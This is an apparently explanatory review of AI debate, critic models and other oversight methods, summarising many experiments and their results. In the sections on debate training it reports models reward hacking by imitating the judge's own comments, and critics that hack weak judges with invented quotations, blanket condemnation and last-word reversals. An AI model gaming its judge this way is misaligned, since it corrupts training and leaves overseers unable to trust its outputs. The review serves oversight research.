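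It is doubtful that the relay increased participation, although Lee and colleagues say it did. Juniors typed 709 characters on average with the relay and 578 without AI, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also didn't send more messages. Only 12 juniors used each version, so the sizes of all these effects are uncertain. The final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and the experiment didn't measure the quality of those decisions.

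Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) did measure accuracy in an older experiment, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They had 120 groups predict whether defendants would reoffend. Group members first answered alone, then saw an AI model's prediction, discussed the case and voted. In most groups, GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate against either that prediction or the group's initial majority view. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion to people who agreed with the view it opposed.

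Of the four advocates tested, only the one that argued against the AI's prediction throughout the discussion significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations. That is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half a case out of the eight each group judged. The p-value was 0.047, so with four tested, the result could easily be chance.

The advocate also helped less with the defendants for whom the AI's advice was worst, and the gain came mainly from the others. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately left Black defendants with few earlier offences out of the training data, and in the test the model predicted correctly for such defendants only 37.5% of the time.

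Having a devil's advocate hardly changed most aspects of the workload that groups reported. But the groups with the most successful advocate rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, even though they were the most accurate. People may therefore dislike a dissenter that improves their decisions, which is a reason not to read too much into the juniors' ratings in the experiment by Lee and colleagues.

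### Showing a split panel to its reader

Showing three views seems reasonable. Tsuchiya and Baba found a benefit from three advisers on two tasks and no further benefit from five. A company can still run more agents if the document groups them by position and gives the best reason for each position. The objection can be short. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a devil's advocate in a hiring discussion is prompted to state the current consensus, pick a rival candidate and give factual reasons for that candidate in no more than 75 words.

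There is much less evidence about order, because none of these experiments varied it. Tsuchiya and Baba asked people for their own answer before showing them any advice, as did Chiang and colleagues. This seems a good default, since people who have committed to an answer can notice when they change it. The manager could write down what would make the move safe, then read the recommendation with the objection beside the claim it disputes. If the objection is at the end of the document, the manager may decide before reading it.

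Readers can also skip an objection, as some of the seniors did. Lee and colleagues suggest asking each group member to reply briefly to a counterargument before the group decides. They haven't tested this, and it would take time, but writing one sentence about the backup is little extra work for a decision like the migration.

Whether to show vote counts is also an open question, because participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment could always count the votes themselves. They responded strongly to the split, so a count can do harm when it looks like stronger evidence than it is. A count is useful when the agents' track records are known and they mostly make different mistakes. If all three agents run on the same model and have read the same documents, "two to one" makes the two approvals look like independent confirmations. The migration document should therefore state first that nobody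 has restored the backup, and then that two agents approved the move without evidence that a restore would work.

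## Debate as a method of AI oversight

The manager can settle the dispute over the migration by ordering a restore test. Debate as an oversight method is meant for harder cases, in which the judge has no such test and knows less than the AI systems giving the answers. Irving and colleagues describe three levels of difficulty. On some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. On others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person can't do the task but can recognise a good attempt. On the hardest, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice.

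The last case is a problem for training because developers often train language models by rewarding answers that a person or another model judges to be good. If the judge can't tell a sound answer from one that is merely convincing, training rewards both. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) examines an approach in which AI systems assist the weaker judge, and debate is one way for them to do so.

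### How the game works

The version that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 has five steps:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

A training algorithm then adjusts the agents to win more often, usually by having a model play against itself. After training, the model can skip the debate and give its answer from step 2, which training has hopefully made more honest.

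Both agents can give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues hope that well-trained agents will both tell the truth, because a lie gives the opponent something to attack. That hope depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say only experiments can confirm for any particular setting.

The argument for this claim is that a false answer needs supporting claims, and the opponent only has to refute one of them. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly says 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to say 11 for the rest, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, points to that half, and Alice has to split it again.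 After at most seven splits, she is claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to add up the subtotals and check that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a trillion numbers would take about 40 splits.

For debate to work, judges have to follow an unusual rule. An agent wins if it refutes one of its opponent's points, even if it never answers another. Irving and colleagues worry that people may find this unnatural and keep believing the unanswered point. The rule also needs adjusting when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. In such cases, agents have to state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack only the overconfident claims.

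Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when those pixels were random. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, which is a good reason to make agents state their answers before they argue. The liar could only reveal real pixels, a safeguard that most arguments in words lack.

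### What the mathematical result assumes

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much a weak judge could learn from a debate. The judge is a computer program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Working alone, it can solve the class of problems called P. If one agent gives it an answer to check, it can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Each further round of argument lets it handle problems that seem harder still. When the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

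The theorem assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final statement. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and discuss how a human judge could fail. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion (*belief bias*). The outcome of a debate about a long proof may also depend on one step in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied.

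### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The prime-counting game works because Bob always knows which half contains the error. An *obfuscated argument* is a flawed argument whose flaw nobody can locate, so it is harder to refute than to produce. Suppose Alice gives an argument with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob knows her conclusion is false because he reached the opposite one by another route. If he attacks a step at random, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. He can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but the judge can't reward him for that, because he could say the same about a correct argument.

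One reply is to design games that an honest agent can win with limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that such games exist for certain problems, and that the agent arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger reward whatever its opponent does. As Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) explain in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, this line of work represents the task as a computation that occasionally relies on a person's judgement, and it treats those judgements as correct by definition. The games therefore help an honest agent that can lay out its reasoning as such a computation, but not one that knows the answer from experience and can't break it down into steps.

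*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by the same three researchers (2025), changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true instead of having to name the false one. The guarantee requires a conclusion that doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities, which rules out some long and delicate arguments. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game on long texts and report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

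### Early experiments and hidden evidence

Researchers can't yet test debate on systems that far surpass people at everything, so they give the debaters information that the judge lacks. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes debates in which only the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. They can show the judge quotations that the system has verified.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge can question it, but no opponent argues back. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is a stand-in for ordinary training with human feedback, but a rather harsh one, because a real assistant should be wrong less often.

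The first experiments with hidden stories, by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, found that debates of one or two turns didn't help human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that longer debates between people made judges more accurate than consultancy did. Zhang and colleagues attributed many of the judges' errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues obtained good results with language models as debaters. Judges did better when the debaters were stronger models, and better still when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness.

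Results were weaker when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate still beat consultancy but didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Consistent with this, Elasky and colleagues later found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

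The difference makes sense because a certified quotation gives the judge a new fact it can trust, like an entry from the maintenance log in the migration case. When no text is hidden, the debaters can offer only reasoning, and the judge has to be good enough to assess it. A more capable AI system would often have only reasoning to offer, so the strongest early results came from the easier version of the problem.

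### People and AI models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without hidden text on 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about technologies that few people know well. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it only paid for research and then lost interest. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the second. Carro and colleagues asked participants about such general beliefs first, and kept the numbers of people with true and false beliefs roughly equal.

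Each participant chose a statement, then either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
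| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate. It changed a larger share of answers than debate did, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, as one would expect if people tended to believe whatever the consultant said.

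#### Whether debate beat consultancy

Carro and colleagues compared debate and consultancy each with its own starting point. They don't report a test of debate against consultancy for human judges, and a significant result for one method and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the two methods differ.

Accuracy rose 16.3 points with debate and fell 2.5 points with consultancy. The difference is about 19 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 36, based on a rough calculation from the published counts. This favours debate, but the debate group happened to start well below 50% accuracy, so it had more wrong answers to correct.

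Another 232 participants read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others. When they were included, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, and debate's advantage over consultancy shrank to 13 points, with an interval from about −3 to 28. The larger sample gives good evidence that reading a debate helped people somewhat, but it doesn't establish whether debate helped more than consultancy, mainly because only 80 people tried consultancy.

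Even after a debate, participants answered about 40% of two-option questions incorrectly. Those who started with a false general belief did worst, although their accuracy rose from 20% before the debate to 44% after it. Participants made only 28% of their judgements with at least 85% confidence. Those judgements were correct 75% of the time, so an overseer could act on them and send the rest for further review.

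#### Voting among human judges

Carro and colleagues also sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a gain of only two groups in each case, so most of the benefit came from voting itself.

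The groups improved by 19 points and their members by 13. The jury theorem probably explains the difference, since majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%, whichever side the voters start on. The analysis constructed these groups from the answers people gave before any discussion. Some participants then discussed the debate in small groups. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% just before the discussion to 62.2% after it, while their confidence kept rising.

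#### AI judges

Carro and colleagues then gave the same debates to eight AI models, which were all weaker than the debater by general benchmarks:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
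| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly before the debate, so their accuracy had little room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that Carro and colleagues tested with both methods, and its final accuracy was about the same after consultancy (76.6%) as after debate.

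The small models' losses came largely from a bias toward whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the defender of the true statement went first and 27.3% when the defender went second. An overseer could catch this by running every debate in both orders and discarding the verdicts that change.

Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a false general belief so that they would start out wrong. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more likely to side with its assigned belief, whether true or false. But the researchers had told it both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective for good reasons, so the result may reflect instruction-following more than persuasion.

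#### Minority judges who give up the right answer

Some of these AI judges also discussed the debate in panels. Each panel included both judges assigned true beliefs and judges assigned false ones. The next table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer.

| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
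| Three judges from different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, minority judges gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, though the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. This happened even though the judges with the right answer were more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result could challenge the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judges were peers in a discussion, with no reward for winning. There is better evidence that pressure to agree does harm, since accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when panels of three identical judges had to reach a consensus.

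Panels that mixed different models did better. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and the difference in how minorities behaved was significant. The judges in these panels also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from using different models.

### Training with debate

The 2018 proposal was to train the debaters, but none of these experiments did. Training could make debate work better, if the agents learn to find flaws, or worse, if they learn to fool the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain from such training, using debates about stories the judge could not read.

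#### Less reward hacking at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies a different benefit of debate. Reward hacking is when a model learns to exploit errors in how its trainer scores it instead of getting better at the task. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI model provides the score.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and didn't change during training. In the baseline, the model solved a problem and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts each time. If six favoured the solution,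 the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

The baseline model soon learned to cheat by writing comments in its solutions that looked as if the judge had written them. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

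With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that ceiling. The stability matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when a model has passed its peak. They need a method that stays accurate even if they train too long.

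Slower training may explain part of that stability. To keep the two-player game under control, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A model that learns more slowly would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The critic probably did contribute, since a version in which the solver could reply to the critic held up better than one with a single critique when the judge was deliberately weakened.

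However, the critic also learned to attack correct solutions, even when its prompt included an instruction to confirm them, because only attacks earned a reward. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge mistook for quality. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default, but they acknowledge that a short limit also prevents a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

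#### Critics that learn to exploit the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, saw a more severe form of this. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver became more accurate, and its final accuracy was between that of a consultancy baseline and that of a model trained on the correct answers. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

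The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the game, it learned to call the solution correct in its first critique and then denounce it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

Each method had one training run, and Wells and colleagues say they put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems. This left the critic with few real errors to find, so inventing errors was the obvious way to win.

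In the original game, Irving and colleagues let each agent choose what to defend, so an agent could agree with a correct answer. In both projects, the critic instead earned more whenever the judge rejected the solution, which gave it an incentive to argue against even correct solutions. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critiques that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both agents write their final statements at the same time. They don't yet know whether these changes would work or whether the critic would find another way to mislead the judge.

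A critic trained this way would object to correct drafts about as readily as to wrong ones. This may not matter much if developers keep only the solver, which improved in both projects. But if they reused the critic to review real work, a proposer that acted on its objections would make many correct drafts worse.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for including a critic. In its experiment, a program generated up to 20 solutions to each coding question and kept the one the judge rated highest. Picking solutions this way raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed that effect. The experiment used only ten questions, and the small gains in accuracy weren't significant.

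### Judges with systematic errors

A judge's predictable errors are more harmful than random ones because a dishonest debater can exploit them. Suppose that a judge assesses 99% of simple statements correctly. If its mistakes are random, a lie survives about one time in 100. But if the judge always believes a certain kind of false statement, a debater that can steer the argument towards one may win nearly every time. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform against an opponent that has studied it.

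According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a jury may reduce this risk if its members have different blind spots.

The results from Carro and colleagues fit this argument, but their experiment tested it only partly. Enlarging a panel of identical AI judges from three to seven brought no significant gain, while discussion helped the mixed panel of seven. However, the debaters defended fixed statements and were not trained to exploit the judges. A proper test would train debaters against a jury of identical judges and against a mixed jury, then compare how quickly each jury's verdicts became unreliable.

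### Use outside research

As far as the public record shows, debate remains a research method. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production. Companies could be using them privately, since they don't publish everything about how they train their models.

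*An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sketches what a company would have to show before it relied on debate. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One based on debate would need evidence that agents which win debates are also honest. The critics' behavior in the training experiments suggests that agents can win debates without being honest.

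As Zhang and colleagues observe, most people who check an AI system's answer today do something closer to consultancy than to debate. They question one model about its own answer, and no opponent points out what it has left out.

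## Critique, preserved dissent and debate compared

Critic agents, preserved dissent and oversight debate all depend on one AI system disagreeing with another, but they are meant for different jobs.

| | Critic agent | Preserved dissent | Oversight debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve a draft | Show a decision-maker an objection that the majority didn't accept | Help a weaker judge tell right answers from wrong ones |
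| Who opposes | An agent that reviews the proposer's work | Any agent that disagrees with the majority | A rival debater or a critic |
| Sincere or assigned | Assigned to look for faults, usually free to find none | Sincere, unless the system demands dissent from every agent | Assigned when the rules fix each side's position, sincere when agents choose their own |
| Who decides | Usually the proposer | The reader, or a rule that gives the minority some weight | The judge |
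| What happens to the losing view | It usually vanishes from the final draft | It stays in the document with its reasons | It stays in the transcript, but not in the verdict |
| Trained or prompted | Mostly prompted, sometimes trained | Prompted | Meant for training, though most experiments only prompt |
| Cost | About 4.5 times the tokens of a single draft in Adversarial Review | A panel of agents, plus a cheap synthesis | Two to four times the cost of one critique and a verdict |

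The boundaries between critique, preserved dissent and debate aren't strict. A critic can advise a judge instead of the proposer, which amounts to a very short debate. Researchers first tried this with human judges.

### Critics that help people find flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Human reviewers looked for flaws in summaries of long texts, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Those with critiques reported about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time.

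Reviewers could have reported more flaws only because they accepted whatever the model suggested. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that its writer recorded. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers'. But assisted reviewers wrote more critiques, and based on these figures, the number of invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

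Saunders and colleagues also found signs that a model could sometimes tell that an answer was flawed without naming the flaw. They saw no clear evidence that larger models closed this gap. A critic that doesn't name the flaw is of limited use to a judge, who needs something specific to check.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of code rather than summaries. Contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and then ranked several critiques of the code. The researchers used these rankings to train a critic called CriticGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of human contractors in 63% of cases. It also caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

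Critiques that made more claims identified more real bugs but also included more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that lets the user choose how to balance the two, but they didn't know which balance was best for training. Contractors who edited the critic's output caught about as many bugs as the critic alone. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering out bad objections.

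CriticGPT also found problems in answers that a human had rated flawless. When it reported one, a reviewer who read the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did this for only 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison slightly overstates the critic's effect, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem.

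OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to integrate such critics into how people rate answers for training. In the accompanying paper, McAleese and colleagues warned that a single critique might be much weaker than a multi-turn debate.

### A critic and a weaker AI judge

Elasky and colleagues tested both, with AI models as judges. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The proposer and critic then give two rounds of speeches, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The critic is told that it loses if it rejects a solution that the judge finds correct, so it has less reason to attack everything than the critics in the debate training experiments had.

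The baseline is a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution rather than an assigned answer, which makes the comparison fairer. The judge also sees the whole problem, including all the evidence.

The problems were 976 programming tasks, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. All the debaters solved more of these problems on their own than their judges did.

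The main score is *macro-F1*. For each label, "correct" and "incorrect", it starts from

F1 = 2h / (2h + x + m),

where h is the number of solutions that rightly get the label, x the number that wrongly get it, and m the number that should have got it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 74% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.43, because it scores zero on the incorrect ones.

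| Debaters and judge | Problems | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Wrong solutions approved, consultancy | Wrong solutions approved, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 27.7% | 18.5% |
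| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points, not significant | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant | 13.3% | 14.9% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems, including those the proposer solved correctly. The effect was larger among wrong programs alone, where the larger Qwen judge approved about 61% after consultancy and 33% after debate. Approving a wrong program is the more important kind of error in training because it rewards the mistake.

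For the first pairing, the 14-point gain in macro-F1 corresponds to a drop of only 7.4 points in wrong verdicts, from 19.5% to 12.1%. The puzzle results are rather imprecise, with 95% intervals from about 6 to 23 points for Gemini and 6 to 26 for Claude. The two null results are consistent with a gain of a few points.

For the first pairing, the gain from debate depended heavily on how well the judge did without a critic. Under the original prompt, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a counterexample. A simpler prompt improved its verdicts after consultancy, and the gain fell to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with the 122-billion-parameter model cut the gain to 3.3 points, and with both changes it was 1.9 points, which wasn't significant. Debate scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four versions, while consultancy rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.82.

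#### When the critic makes a difference

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

To test the second condition, they had Claude Opus read transcripts and note whether the judge did any checking itself, such as working through the program by hand. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

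| Judge | Judge's errors, solution only | Critic's errors | Judge checked, solution only | Judge checked, with one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 10.7% | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.1% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.9% | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 61% | 25% |

In the first three pairings, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge or slightly worse, and the judge mostly stopped checking once a critic had responded.

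One programming task asked for a tree, a branching diagram, in which certain sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that were too small to be possible. Without a critic, the larger Qwen judge worked through the examples in the question and approved the program. In the debate, the critic explained the minimum possible total. The judge then tried three points and a total of 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

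The gpt-oss judge received an equally useful objection but wrongly rejected it. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic identified that input, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge wrote that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results can't show which matters more. The pairings that benefited also used the more capable models, so general ability could explain some of the pattern. No person checked Claude Opus's labels, but a slightly unreliable reviewer would not account for a fall from 67% to 16%.

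The first condition may also be too strict as a general rule. A critic that makes as many errors as the judge could still help if it made them on different problems and gave reasons the judge could verify. None of the five pairings tests that case separately.

Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. Anyone who trusted the critic could have dropped the judge and used the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as the label. Debate as oversight keeps a judge because the critic might be dishonest, but these experiments didn't include a dishonest critic.

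#### What rebuttals added

Elasky and colleagues also gave the judge only the solution and the critic's first assessment, without the later speeches. In the pairings that benefited from debate, the judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases:

| Judge | Wrong verdicts, one critique | Wrong verdicts, full debate | Cost per problem, one critique | Cost per problem, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
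| Qwen3.5-35B | 11.3% | 12.1% | $0.021 | $0.059 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% | 8.3% | $0.13 | $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0% | 19.3% | $0.76 | $1.55 |

The costs exclude the proposer's original solution, which both versions need. None of the differences in macro-F1 was statistically significant, so a single critique provided nearly all the benefit for a quarter to half the cost.

Rebuttals did affect the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, changing 104 of its verdicts from rejection to approval and only 28 from approval to rejection. It rejected fewer correct programs but approved more wrong ones, so its overall error rate barely changed. The rebuttals seem to have made it more likely to side with the proposer, whether or not the proposer was right.

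Extra text from the proposer's side wasn't a substitute for a critic. A preliminary test on the two Qwen pairings added a second consultant, which defended its own independent solution. Macro-F1 didn't change significantly with the larger judge and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

The critics rejected correct puzzle solutions in at most 1.7% of all cases, compared with 3.0% to 10.7% for correct programs. A judge that can't run a program may believe a false account of what it does, whereas a false rule for a puzzle is easy to test against the examples. In one case, the critic skipped a line while tracing a correct program, then repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. A rebuttal gives the judge the correction even when the critic ignores it.

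These results come from tasks with unusually reliable marking. In earlier debates on another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, judges wrongly approved 90% of failing programs after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues blamed the benchmark, and an automated review later flagged problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks, such as tests that contradicted the instructions. That explanation is plausible, but most recommendations look more like an ambiguous specification than a puzzle with one correct grid. The debaters also weren't trained in these experiments, so the results measure the value of rebuttals for a single verdict, not in training.

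### Resolving a disagreement instead of judging it

Opposing AIs can also try to settle their dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from human mediation. Two AI consultants answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, a disputed premise, step or sub-question that causes the disagreement. Each then states its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. The process stops when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

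For the migration, the crux would be whether anyone has restored the backup. Both sides accept the tests of the new system and the weekend schedule, so they would stop discussing them.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one consultant was right and the other wrong. Two small models served as judges. In the standard debate, each consultant had to defend its first answer throughout.

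| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the better consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The paper's headline gain of 12.9% is the percentage-point difference between disagreement resolution and standard debate. Standard debate is an easy baseline to beat because it did no better than choosing randomly between the two answers, which would score 50% since one of them was always right. The gain over two consultants who never interact was 5.1 points. Always taking Claude's or Kimi's first answer would have done slightly better on average than any of the methods, though disagreement resolution did beat Kimi alone.

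The average also combines pairs with very different results. The gain over debate was 21.3 points for GLM and Kimi but 4.3 for GPT-4o and Claude, which did worse with disagreement resolution than when they gave separate advice.

The judge had very little to do. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of disputes, and the judge accepted nearly every agreement. Suppose that a share t of disputes ends in agreement on the right answer and a share u stays unresolved, and that the judge picks the right side of an unresolved dispute with probability q. Then accuracy is roughly

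t + uq,

compared with q for a standard debate, which never resolves anything. When u is close to zero, disagreement resolution does better if t is greater than q. A stronger judge raises q and hardly changes t. This fits what Jiang and colleagues found when they varied the judge for GPT-4o and Claude. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead with the weakest judges but about three to four points behind with stronger ones.

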